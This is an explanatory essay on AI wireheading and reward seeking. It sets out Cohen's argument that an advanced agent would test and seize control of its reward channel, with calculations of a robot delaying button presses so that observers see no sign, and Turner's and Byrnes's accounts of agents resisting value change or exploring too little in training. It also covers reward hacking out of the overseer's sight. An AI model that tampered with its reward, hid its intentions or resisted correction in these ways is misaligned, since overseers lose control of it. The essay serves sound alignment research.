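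The agent has to work out what determines its reward, and it has at least two hypotheses to consider. The reward could equal the number on the display (the box hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the camera hypothesis). Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the display is further from the agent's computation than the camera. The two numbers have always matched so far, so past rewards don't favour either hypothesis.

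The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera sees. It can write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the lens while the display shows 0.4. The software reads the 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, which rules out the hypothesis that reward depends on the display. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. Cohen argues that the best way to do that over a long period is to gain enough power that nobody can ever take the paper away.

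The robot is in the same position if it has only received a reward after putting rubbish in the bin. Its reward might come from the rubbish going in, from the person's approval or from the button going down. The robot could tell these apart by pressing the button itself while the bin is empty.

Cohen lists six assumptions. Four of them lead to the test:

- An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
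- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
- It can test between them cheaply.

The remaining two assumptions are that the agent's actions give it some way to gain permanent control over its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people trying to stop it. Cohen's conclusion about catastrophe depends on both, but an agent could carry out the test even if neither held.

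### What a test is worth

We can calculate the value of testing the button. The robot has 100 steps left, and binning gives a reward of 0.6 per step. With probability q, the button works and every press gives a reward of 1.0. Otherwise, a press gives no reward and wastes a step. The robot can press the button at the first step, then spend the remaining steps on whichever action gives more reward.

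If the robot never tests, it earns 60. If it tests and the button works, it earns 100. If it tests and the button is dead, it earns 99 × 0.6 = 59.4. Testing is better on average when

100q + 59.4(1 − q) > 60

which means q > 0.6/40.6, or about 1.5%.

So the robot should try the button even if it is 98% sure that nothing will happen. If it had to commit to either binning or pressing for all 100 steps, it would choose the button only if the chance of it working were above 60%. The difference is entirely due to the robot being able to return to binning after a failed test, which loses 0.6 reward once, while a successful test gains 0.4 on every step that follows.

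When q is 5%, the robot's planning leads it to explore by pressing the button for the first time. The robot expects less reward from this press than from binning, but presses to learn from the result. When q is above 60%, pressing is the better choice even for a single step, so the press is not exploratory.

For a job with N steps left, the break-even probability is

q = 0.6 / (0.4N + 0.6)

The q above which testing is worthwhile is 60% with 1 step left, 23% with 5, 13% with 10, and 0.015% with 10,000. A robot with a q of 2% will test if it learns about the button with at least 74 steps to go, but not if it learns later. Cohen makes the same point with an agent that shouldn't test because it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. With the robot's payoffs, testing at those odds would make sense only in a job of more than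 about 1.5 billion steps.

### When a test could end the job

So far the worst outcome of a test has been one wasted step. Now suppose there is also a probability s that the first press leads someone to switch the robot off for good, before it receives any reward for that press. Later presses carry no further risk. Testing is then better only when

(1 − s)(59.4 + 40.6q) > 60

The highest risk at which a test is still worthwhile depends on how likely the button is to work:

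| Probability that the button works | Highest acceptable risk of shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% |

A robot that is certain the button gives the maximum reward will therefore not press it if the first press is more than 40% likely to get the robot switched off. At the other end of the table, where the button is unlikely to give that reward, even the slightest risk of being switched off makes it not worth trying.

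Making the job longer now raises the acceptable risk only slightly. The wasted step matters little in a long job, but the robot also has more to lose from being switched off. With a q of 5%, the acceptable risk rises from 2.3% in a job of 100 steps to 3.2% in one that never ends.

The result changes again if every press carries the risk. Suppose the robot is certain that the button works, but each press has a 2% chance of getting the robot switched off before the reward arrives. Its best plan is to bin rubbish for the first 75 steps and press the button for the last 25, when it has less future reward to lose. The risk only delays the first press, so anyone who watched just the first 75 steps would see no sign that the robot was going to press the button.

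Ring and Orseau reach a related result by letting the environment read and rewrite their agents' code. A reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so the main thing it can still lose is its own program. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour matches that of a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They also describe an environment that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

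### How well the assumptions hold

To support the assumption about forming hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts to find out what scores points. He accepts that for some narrow tasks, training could produce a policy that works well without any such reasoning. The assumption seems reasonable for agents that have to learn new tasks. But an agent can form hypotheses about which objects in a game score points without forming any about the computer that keeps the score, so the example doesn't show that an agent would form hypotheses about the camera.

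Whether the agent gets that far depends on how plausible it initially finds the camera hypothesis. This part of the argument depends most on the setting. Cohen expects the assumption to fail for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is a very simple hypothesis, while the alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it and a way to interfere with that computer. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work would need to add much less.

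AIXI's weights give a rough idea of how much more complex the camera hypothesis would have to be to bring q below the break-even point. If these are the only two hypotheses, the robot's payoffs apply and the camera hypothesis needs k more bits, then q is 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). A job of 100 steps requires seven extra bits, a job of 10,000 steps requires thirteen, and a job of a million steps requires twenty. Each doubling of the job's length adds only about one bit. Nobody knows how to measure such a bias against the camera hypothesis in a trained neural network, though a designer might hope to build one in.

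One of the podcast's hosts suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the "doesn't count" signal would also have to reach the agent physically. The camera hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees, except when that signal is on", which still fits all the data and is only slightly more complex. He thought that such measures might add up to a large enough bias and said he would like to see people investigate them.

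Rational planning is the assumption that existing evidence most clearly puts in doubt. Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma2 often worked out that an untried button was best and then pressed a different one, which a planner in this section's sense would not do. Cohen's claim, though, concerns agents far more capable than Gemma2.

Cohen lists rational planning as an assumption partly because he has designed an agent that violates it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), he and Hutter point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying wireheading to learn which of its world models is right. Their pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any model it considers sufficiently plausible. For the robot, the worst result of a test is 59.4, from the model in which the button is dead, while binning gives 60 in both models.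 The pessimistic robot therefore never tests, whatever q is, as long as it still considers the dead-button model sufficiently plausible.

Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a test that requires little sacrifice. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, adds that the test must not risk much reward. A chess program can hardly meet this condition because it can only move pieces. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards also has less reason to test, because the experiment uses up more of the time that matters to it. This short-sightedness does not protect against a shortcut that the agent already expects to work and can take immediately.

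Cohen argues elsewhere in the interview that an agent would be switched off if it did something visibly bad without first securing control, and that such tampering would therefore be a poor plan. An agent can then test a shortcut safely only if the test looks harmless or nobody is watching. Holding up a sheet of paper might look harmless, but opening a panel and rewiring the reward channel probably wouldn't. The risk of shutdown also deters only agents that know about it, so a robot that doesn't expect anyone to react will press the button however closely people are watching.

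Cohen's proposals for containing an agent mostly target the last two assumptions. In one, the agent shares a sealed room with its operator and cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The room doesn't stop the agent from trying a shortcut, but it limits the harm a shortcut can do. The agent might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which Cohen calls bad but not a disaster.

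### Whether training produces such a planner

The main objection is that practical training may not produce an agent that ranks plans by predicted reward. The robot's world model could correctly predict that a press brings a reward of 1, but the robot could still choose using learned values that don't yet reflect this. It would then never make the decision that the calculation about testing describes. Turner's essay is the best-known statement of this view, and the podcast's hosts put it to Cohen.

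He answered that an agent facing one new game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. Any such observation reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent could interfere with. He also doubted that any system could get far more reward than a person would without trying to get it.

Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about words. He would describe a chess program as believing that its reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win. In his terms, an agent that cares only about rubbish in the bin is a reward maximiser with an overwhelming bias towards one hypothesis about reward. This translation works, but it leaves open how often training creates such a bias. Turner expects the robot to keep putting rubbish in the bin, whereas Cohen expects the bias to damage an agent's abilities, and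 so to become less common as training methods improve.

The hosts also raised the comparison with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who mostly don't care about maximising how many they have. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and can learn only from what actually happens. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for people to evolve to take advantage of them. A learning algorithm with a good world model could generate imagined situations that include sperm banks and train the policy on those.

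The same method could lead the robot to the button. If its world model predicts a reward for pressing, the algorithm can simulate thousands of presses and make the policy more likely to press after each one, before the robot has touched anything. The first real press would then result from training on predicted reward, even if the finished policy did no planning. This works only if the algorithm updates the policy on predicted rewards. If it updates the policy only on rewards the robot has received, the world model can predict exactly what the button does without the policy having had any training that favours pressing it.

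## Why knowing about a reward need not create a desire for it

Byrnes expects this gap between prediction and choice in the agents he studies, and he uses himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine, but he has read neuroscience papers about how it acts on the brain and is confident it would give him very intense feelings. Yet when he imagines taking it, he feels almost nothing either way. He points out that people don't get addicted to cocaine from reading about it, only from using it.

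### Predicting a reward and valuing it

In Byrnes's model of an agent, the world model produces thoughts, such as "I will press the button and then a reward will arrive", and the agent acts on those that its value function scores well. The world model learns from everything the agent observes, including wiring diagrams and other people pressing the button, but the value function learns only from the rewards the agent receives.

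In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a learning rule that changes an agent's desires when a reward differs from what the agent predicted. The rule relies on heuristics that don't require understanding the world, such as changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment. Learning about a reward from a wiring diagram doesn't trigger this change, because no reward has arrived.

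If the robot's world model gives a 99% probability that a press will bring a reward of 1, its value function might still score the press at 0 and binning at 1. The world model can also represent that the value function underrates the press. According to Byrnes, this doesn't correct the value function, which still determines what the robot does.

The value function scores thoughts, so it can score the same action differently under different descriptions. In Byrnes's example, "going to the gym" may appeal to someone less than "going to the gym to get muscular". The robot could likewise value "press the button" and "get a reward now" differently, although both involve the same arm movement. Its choice therefore depends on which ideas have gained value and which of them it has in mind.

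### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, which is wanting more reward and caring about nothing else. If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

To want reward, an agent needs a concept of reward, and its learning rule must have attached some value to that concept. A strong drive for reward also requires that nothing else has gained value. Byrnes thinks a strong drive is trivially easy to avoid, because it is ruled out if the robot's learning rule has ever credited cans or bins with a success. He thinks a weak drive is much harder to avoid and expects brain-like AI to have one by default.

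A weak drive may be enough to make the robot press the button for the first time. Suppose the thought of getting a reward has a value of 0.01 and binning rubbish has a value of 1. The robot will keep binning while there is rubbish on the floor. But once the floor is clean and the only alternative is standing still, which has a value of 0, a greedy robot will press the button. Byrnes's argument therefore better explains why the robot wouldn't abandon its work for the button than why it would never press it.

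A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, who has researched dopamine and decision-making, disagrees with his account of people and argues that they do pursue reward, but do it badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfect experiences. The contributor suggests that they imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs all the pleasures. On this view, a more capable agent would estimate its future reward more accurately and pursue it more strictly.

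Byrnes answered a similar argument by saying that he likes to think he is pretty smart, but he doesn't want to take addictive drugs. In his model, intelligence improves an agent's predictions, but its value function still has to learn from rewards. The disagreement is about whether a capable agent's value function would become accurate for rewards the agent has never received.

### How the idea of reward gains value

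Byrnes discusses three factors that affect whether an agent comes to value reward itself: timing, priors, and a tendency for the first good predictor to keep the credit.

The learning rule mostly credits what the agent had in mind just before an unexpected reward. In the robot's case, the can drops, the person's hand moves, the button goes down and the reward arrives. The robot can register the reward only after it arrives, so the thought of having received it comes too late to get most of the credit. But the robot could also think about the reward in advance, and an agent that reasons before acting may do so often.

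*Reward button alignment* shows how designers could use timing to influence what an agent wants. In one set-up, the agent watches a video feed of a person pressing its reward button. The press is a clear event just before each reward, so the agent comes to want the person to press the button. In another, the agent sends an email, and people pause the agent while they read and score the message, then give the reward as soon as they restart it. The agent never sees anyone react, so it comes to find sending a good email satisfying in itself.

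The robot with the bin sees every press, so on this account it could come to value the press as well as the binning. Turner expects it to stay with binning. Asked about this in the comments, Byrnes saw no contradiction. He takes Turner to be arguing that a desire for the press isn't inevitable, while he was describing how to create one on purpose. He thinks Turner probably had model-free training in mind. He also distinguishes wanting the press from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting the brain signal that eating produces.

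Priors are built-in biases about what can get credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness, but they don't easily learn the opposite pairings. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about taste but not about sounds. He thinks there may also be a bias towards simple sensory cues over abstract ideas, though he is unsure how it works. Such a bias would favour "can in bin" over "my reward signal". If the robot's value function received only camera images, it could not attach value to the idea of "my reward signal" at all.

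Byrnes calls the third influence "Finders Keepers". A child learns early that eating sweets is rewarding, and learns years later that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. Sweets already predict the reward, so learning about the signals doesn't make the child want them. Kamin found this effect, known as blocking, in rats.

A short calculation shows how it works. Let w₁ be the value attached to "eating sweets" and w₂ the value attached to "my reward signal". When the child has both ideas in mind, the predicted reward is their sum, and the same error updates both:

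δ = r − (w₁ + w₂)

w₁ ← w₁ + αδ and w₂ ← w₂ + αδ

Suppose w₁ has already reached 1 when the child learns about reward signals, so w₂ starts at 0. The next sweet brings a reward of 1, so the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0. Neither value changes, and w₂ stays at 0 however many sweets the child eats.

Now suppose both ideas are present from the start and α is 0.1. The first sweet produces an error of 1 and raises each value to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises each to 0.18. The values keep rising until they add up to 1, which leaves each at 0.5.

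The robot may be somewhere in between, because it may acquire a concept of reward while it is still learning to value binning. The concept then gets half of whatever error is left. With a reward of 1 and an α of 0.1, its final value depends on how many pieces of rubbish the robot has already binned:

| Successes before the robot has a concept of reward | Final value of "my reward signal" |
|---|---|
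| 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.0026 |

Timing and priors would change these figures by changing the learning rates. If both ideas are present from the start but "my reward signal" has a fifth of the other's learning rate, it ends at about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

A value of 0.5 doesn't necessarily make the robot leave its work. The thought of pressing the button scores 0.5, while the thought of binning a can scores 1, because a reward follows binning too. But if these scores add up over repeated actions, pressing the button has the higher total once the robot can press it more than twice in the time it takes to bin a can. With a value of 0.0026, it would have to press almost 400 times in that time.

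Training on many tasks gives the concept of reward a larger share of the value. Suppose the robot learns ten tasks, each with a reward of 1, and has the concept of reward in mind during all of them. Each success raises the value of that concept and of the task the robot completed. By the end, the concept of reward is worth about 0.91 (10/11) and each task about 0.09. This is still a weak drive by Byrnes's definition, but the robot values reward ten times as much as any one task.

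*when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a task that keeps changing. A network repeatedly chooses between a left and a right arm, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that takes no input learns to choose left, and continues to do so after the arms swap. A recurrent network, however, can use its record of past rewards. If it has trained through many swaps, it tries the old arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches with no further training.

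If the designers also gave the recurrent network an input showing which arm gave the reward, it would learn to use that input and could switch arms without first missing a reward. Training on received rewards can therefore produce an agent that acts on information about a reward it hasn't received. Whether this network would do the same with a button on the wall depends on how well its training on arms generalises to buttons.

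Together, these calculations suggest that language models may lack the protection that blocking gives the child. This is an inference, and no experiment described here establishes it. A pretrained model has read about rewards, reward functions and people who cheat on tests before its reinforcement learning begins. Its concept of reward is therefore present from the start, as in the first row of the table. (Designers might try to keep that concept out of what the model learns.)

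The inference depends on the concept of reward being active when the learning rule assigns credit. A model working through an arithmetic problem may not represent reward at all, in which case the concept gets no credit. However, Byrnes's advice on reward buttons fits the idea that the order of learning matters. He recommends introducing the button only after the agent understands the world fairly well, and choosing a button press that the agent can see, so that credit can be assigned to a clear event.

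### What the first press changes

Suppose the robot has been binning cans for months and hits the button by accident. Its estimate for pressing was 0 and the reward is 1, so the error is 1, as large as the error from its first can. This direct evidence raises the estimate for pressing, and the robot becomes more likely to press again.

How much more likely the robot becomes to press the button again depends on the size of the update. A greedy robot that makes small updates would need several presses before it preferred the button. Byrnes expects brain-like agents to learn much faster. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can plan a return visit, including booking a table and finding the right bus. Byrnes therefore thinks a few presses would be enough. He doesn't think all reinforcement learning needs millions of rewards, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did.

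Because of this error, blocking also no longer prevents the idea of reward from gaining value, even if the robot first spent months learning to value cans. Nothing had predicted the reward from this press, so the learning rule can raise the value of anything the robot was thinking about at the time. If the robot was thinking about both the button and its own reward signal, and both start with a value of 0, each ends at 0.5 after enough presses.

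Repetition can also attach value to the steps before the press. Byrnes recalls that he used to take out his phone because he wanted to check Twitter, but after a while he took it out without knowing why, because the action had acquired a value of its own. A robot could likewise develop a habit of moving towards the wall.

The agent might also overgeneralize from its first press and start pressing other red buttons. Byrnes expects it to find this disappointing and soon learn which button matters. He assumes that the agent keeps learning from its rewards. If its weights were frozen after one press, it could not correct the mistake this way.

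The comparison with drugs works less well for later presses. In a model of addiction that David Redish published in 2004, cocaine causes a positive prediction error whatever the brain predicted, so the error never shrinks to 0. If a drug held the error at 0.5 and the learning rate α were 0.1, each dose would raise the drug's learned value by 0.05, without limit. The learned value of a button that gives an ordinary reward of 1 would level off at 1.

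*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2019) was an early attempt to study this sort of addiction in software. Drawing on Redish's model, the researchers trained Q-learning agents to play Snake on an 8-by-8 board. Ordinary seeds made the snake one square longer. "Drug" seeds gave more reward but made the snake grow faster, which made it harder to keep the game going. In one setting, a drug seed gave 1.5 times the ordinary reward and added four squares. In another, it gave six times the ordinary reward and added eight.

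After up to 22,000 training iterations, agents in both settings ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, though the difference wasn't significant. They also collected less total reward than agents for which drug seeds did nothing. Behzadan and colleagues treat this as a form of wireheading, but acknowledge that the agents may have become stuck on a mediocre strategy that more exploration would fix. By their formula, a drug seed would have to be worth more than 55 ordinary seeds to guarantee addiction on this board, far more than it was worth in either setting.

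The drug seeds also gave an ordinary reward, without the permanent error in Redish's model. The agents knew nothing about the seeds beforehand and at first chose 99% of their moves at random, so they found the drug by accident. The simulation illustrates, on a small scale, how a tempting reward can distort an agent's behaviour after the agent has tried it once.

### When values spread to untried events

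An agent can use a general concept to assign value to an event it has never experienced. Someone playing a video game might dodge a monster's new attack before it has ever hit them, because they predict that it would reduce their health and they already dislike losing health. Similarly, if a robot already values getting reward and predicts that the button delivers reward, it could find the button attractive before first pressing it.

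Byrnes's account allows for this. His agent chooses each plan by generalising from its current world model and value function. He says it is always hard to predict how a learned function will generalise to unfamiliar cases, so the robot's score of 0 for pressing is an assumption about what its value function has learned. A commenter on a related discussion offered to bet that a value function built from the weights of GPT-3, an early large language model, would give a high score to typing a command and then feeling amazingly good.

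In another exchange, Byrnes considered an agent that gets a reward whenever a button on the wall is pressed. He expects the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. But he doesn't think it would necessarily want to open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it had a drawer of similar buttons and regularly wired them up for its own projects.

A commenter thought this balance was too delicate. In the commenter's view, a very simple agent might enjoy watching videos of the button, a smarter one would care about the real button, and one slightly smarter still would realise that the wire leads to its own reward circuit and turn its attention there. Byrnes replied that an agent that kept learning would get no reward from a video, so it would discover that the video wasn't the real button.

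This reply addresses only part of the problem. Experience corrects an agent that values the video, because the video brings no reward, but shorting the wire brings a reward every time, so experience would not correct an agent that values the wire. An agent that wants the button but not the wire may therefore keep that preference only until it tries the wire.

Byrnes accepts that wireheading is an attractor in this sense, since an agent that tried it would want to do it again. His point is that the value function from before the trial decides whether the trial happens. Even a deep understanding of how an addictive drug works, he says, doesn't get anyone hooked on it. (He also thinks that an agent may refuse to try the wire because it foresees how its values would change.)

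That reply shows that an agent can understand a shortcut without wanting it, but not how often training will produce such an agent. Byrnes thinks a robot controlled by a remote with a reward button might or might not want to grab the remote. He also thinks the agent in *Reward button alignment* probably wouldn't want reward for its own sake, though he can't rule it out. In a discussion of Turner's essay, he said he would soften the claim that an agent won't try to maximise reward by adding the word "necessarily". The game example is consistent with that weaker claim. Whether a particular robot presses the button depends on how much value its training has attached to concepts that apply to pressing it.

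### When a learned reward model covers the shortcut

A planner may also have a learned reward model, which predicts the reward at each step instead of the total future reward. Byrnes's agent has one alongside its value function, as does MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. The reward model also learns from received rewards, but it will still output a number when the planner queries it about a press that has never happened.

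The robot's past rewards fit more than one reward model, as with Cohen's box and camera. A model that links reward to the button going down would predict a reward of 1 if the robot pressed the button itself, while one that links reward to rubbish going into the bin would predict 0.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a related difficulty. A flawed world model can generate situations that would never occur in reality, and it isn't clear in advance what reward the reward model should assign to them. Talvitie's method therefore takes into account how the reward model behaves in imagined situations as well as real ones. Unlike those impossible situations, pressing the button could really happen, but the robot's reward model has no examples of it either.

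If the reward model predicts 1 and the value function gives 0, the robot may discover the conflict just by imagining a press. Byrnes writes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that his agent can find such inconsistencies in imagined sequences and change one prediction to match the other. If it changes the value function, with an α of 0.1, 22 imagined presses would raise the value of pressing from 0 to about 0.9. That could lead to a first real press, as could training a policy on simulated presses.

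Byrnes adds that only the learning rule, using actual rewards, can systematically shift an agent's desires towards particular things in the world. Actual rewards would eventually correct a reward model that was wrong about the button, but only after the agent had pressed it once. If the button works, the reward confirms the model's prediction.

Planning makes such a mistake more likely to matter, because a planner chooses the plan with the highest score. Suppose the robot considers a thousand untried plans that would all bring no reward, and its reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35. The highest predicted reward among these plans will be about 1.1 on average, more than the 1 the robot expects from binning. The robot will therefore try a useless plan, receive nothing, and lower its prediction. If an overrated plan it tries is instead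 a working shortcut, the robot will receive the reward and have reason to use the shortcut again.

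## When an agent deliberately avoids a shortcut

A robot that cares about getting rubbish into the bin may have a reason not to press the button if it can foresee how pressing it would change its values. This robot refuses because it understands what the button would do, whereas the robot described so far ignored the button because nothing attracted it.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that capable agents will tend to behave this way. Applied to the robot, his argument has four steps:

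1. Each reward strengthens whatever in the robot's policy led to the rewarded action. When the robot bins a can and the person presses the button, the update strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish, gripping it and carrying it to the bin.
2. After many such updates, the robot cares about rubbish being in the bin. It has not learned to act for the sake of reward, because thoughts about reward played no part in the actions that training strengthened.
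3. The robot becomes capable enough to predict what a press would do to it. The reward would strengthen its decision to press, and it would come to care about pressing instead of rubbish.
4. A robot that cared about pressing would bin less rubbish. The robot judges that future by the values it has now, so it doesn't press.

Turner expects the same of agents with most other goals, because an agent that stops wanting something usually gets less of it. This motive is called goal preservation. He thinks capable agents will also value reward itself, but less than they value things like binned rubbish.

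He predicts that training won't usually produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He wrote in 2025 that this was never a claim about reward hacking. The robot, for example, could hack its reward without being a reward optimizer. If it values the sight of a can dropping into the bin, reusing the same rubbish would give it more of what it values. Wanting to preserve its goals would give it little reason to stop, since it would still value the same thing.

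### Declining to explore

Turner also argues that a useful agent won't explore wireheading, because it won't try every action. An agent that did would soon kill itself. He says real learners need not behave like agents that use value iteration, a method that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. Under that method, a large enough reward anywhere in the world eventually determines what the agent does, so it would set off for cocaine on the other side of the world if the cocaine were rewarding enough.

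He is right that the convergence theorems can't settle the matter, since they assume the very presses they would need to predict. But an agent can skip some actions without skipping this one. Suppose engineers put a gate at the top of the stairs, so that the epsilon-greedy robot can't wreck itself. It no longer tries everything, but it still presses the button by accident after about 60 steps on average. Turner needs a reason why the button would be among the actions the agent skips. (He accepts that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader.)

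Byrnes gave such a reason in the discussion of the essay. An agent that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head, so designers would presumably build an agent that explores only when it wants to and can look ahead before it decides. Such an agent can decline to drop the anvil because it foresees its own death. It can also decline cocaine because it predicts that it would become addicted and stop caring about what it cares about now.

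Byrnes was describing how algorithms might behave, not proposing a safety measure. He would be glad if agents could permanently avoid wireheading, but unhappy if they locked in their values before those values matched what the programmers wanted. A model might deliberately explore too little during training to avoid being changed, whether its current values are good or bad.

### How much a robot has to lose

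The strength of this motive depends on how likely a press is to change the robot's values and how bad that change would be by its present values. Suppose the floor is clean for one step, and then a new piece of rubbish appears at each of the next n steps. The robot currently values each binned piece at 1 and each press at w, where w is less than 1. During the clean step, it can stand still, which scores 0, or press the button. A single press has probability c of changing its values so much that it spends every later step pressing.

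Judged by the robot's present values, the press gains w now and loses cn(1 − w) on average later. The robot should therefore refuse if

c > w / (n(1 − w))

With 99 steps to come and a w of 0.01, a robot that looks ahead refuses to press the button if it sees more than about a 0.01% chance that the press would change it. The same w was enough to make a greedy robot press the button as soon as it ran out of rubbish. The threshold for refusing rises to about 1% if w is 0.5, and to about 10% if w is 0.91, the value that training on ten tasks gave to the idea of reward.

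A longer future makes the robot more cautious, because it has more future rubbish collection to lose. A reward-maximising planner becomes less cautious, because it has more time to benefit from a successful test. A robot that cared only about the present step would have no reason to protect its values.

The robot also has to estimate c correctly, because it will press the button if it wrongly believes that one press is harmless. In *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, a 2022 response to Turner, Leo Gao describes addiction in people as this kind of failure, in which someone doesn't foresee how a drug will change their desires. A robot early in training can't foresee such changes, so Turner would keep the button away from it until it can.

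### Whether training teaches the task or the reward

All of this assumes that the robot came to value binned rubbish more than reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration could explain this preference. He thought an agent would learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Once an agent understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions likely to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, and he expected training to favour whichever approach earns more.

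Turner responds to arguments like this by saying that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also selects for robots that carry rubbish to red objects. This point holds as long as robots in training are rewarded exactly when they do the task, and Christiano doubts that they always will be. Turner also makes the comparison with evolution that the podcast's hosts put to Cohen.

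Another commenter argued that if reward and task differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward, the agent may well never experience the difference. But the commenter said a model trained on human feedback meets small differences all the time, because it can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the person will score highest.

Small differences can have a large effect over a long training run. Suppose the robot usually acts on the thought "put the rubbish in the bin", which earns 0.60 on average. Very occasionally it acts on the thought "do whatever makes the person press the button", which earns 0.62 because it includes tricks such as dropping a can behind the bin when the person can't see. In an idealised policy-gradient method, each update multiplies the odds of the better strategy by exp(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate and Δ is the difference in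 average reward. If η is 0.1 and the better strategy starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, it draws level after

ln(1000) / (0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 3,450 updates

The robot would earn far more by pressing the button itself, but it has never done this, so that reward has had no effect on training. The small differences may still make it more likely to try, because a robot that has learned to do whatever gets the button pressed is more likely to find its own gripper a good way of pressing it.

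Byrnes replied that other things might not be equal, because regularisation, which penalises a network for features such as complexity, could favour a policy that earns slightly less. He also thinks it is hard to predict what an agent will learn from its first few rewards, which might lead it to want the task, the reward or both. If it happened to want the task, and by then understood its own situation, it could avoid cases where the reward does not match the task and so go on wanting the task. This requires the agent to form its values before it meets many of those cases, and to gain enough foresight in time to avoid the rest.

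Turner also doubted that an agent would think about reward early enough for training to strengthen such thoughts. He asked why a robot putting rubbish away in a blue room would think about the reward any more than about the blue wall. Christiano asked how, by that reasoning, GPT-3 came to consider the meanings of words, if at first it registered only statistical associations between them. Turner answered that training does create new computations, but mostly about what the agent needs for its decisions. A network learning to get through a maze has to tell exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent the computer memory that holds its reward.

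Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, because it isn't true in general, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This slightly weakens the second step of his argument, because training might produce thoughts about reward even in an agent that has none.

The argument is weaker still for language models, because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepted in 2025 that training could therefore strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. He says a system would prove him wrong if, across varied tasks, it chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of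 the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. Its designers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.

### Foreseeing the change without wanting the reward

Turner's robot can predict how a reward would change it, but it doesn't choose plans by how much reward they would bring. He gave Christiano the example of an agent that has learned to value raspberries, which each bring a reward of 1. The agent could enter a maze to fetch a blueberry that brings a reward of 100, but it foresees that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, so it stays out.

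One critic called this a "bizarre combination" of abilities. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can presumably predict the reward too, and the critic thought any sensible planner would then fetch the blueberry. The critic expected EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, to do so, but did not report a test.

Another commenter defended Turner by pointing out that a learned value function still scores the plans, as it does in Byrnes's agents. The critic replied that EfficientZero trains its value function on the results of its planning. If planning finds a large reward, the value function learns to rate the path to it highly.

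If imagining a press can raise the value the robot assigns to pressing, not pressing the button would not protect the robot's values, because thinking through the consequences of a press would already change them.

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. This may seem odd for an argument about agents that look ahead, but the note restricts how the agent is trained, and a model-free method can train a network that has learned to predict and plan. (Turner later said that only his analysis was limited to the model-free case, and that the lesson applies more widely.)

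The pseudonymous writer gwern argues that the claim fails even with this restriction, because a network that learns to plan may learn to plan for reward. His example is the recurrent network that switched arms after a few failures. He also points to Go programs that search through possible moves. Their reward depends on winning and not on the margin of victory, so when ahead they give up territory to make the win safer. If they had come to value territory because it usually goes with winning, they would play differently.

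Turner agrees that an agent pursues reward if it makes decisions mostly by explicitly searching for reward. AIXI is such an agent, and he thinks it would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but he knows of no real training method that leads towards AIXI. He does not count AlphaZero as such an agent, because although it searches ahead, it uses a learned network to score the positions it reaches. He suspects the distinction depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into search. Go can't settle the dispute because winning is the only way to get reward in Go, so a program pursuing either one would make the same moves.

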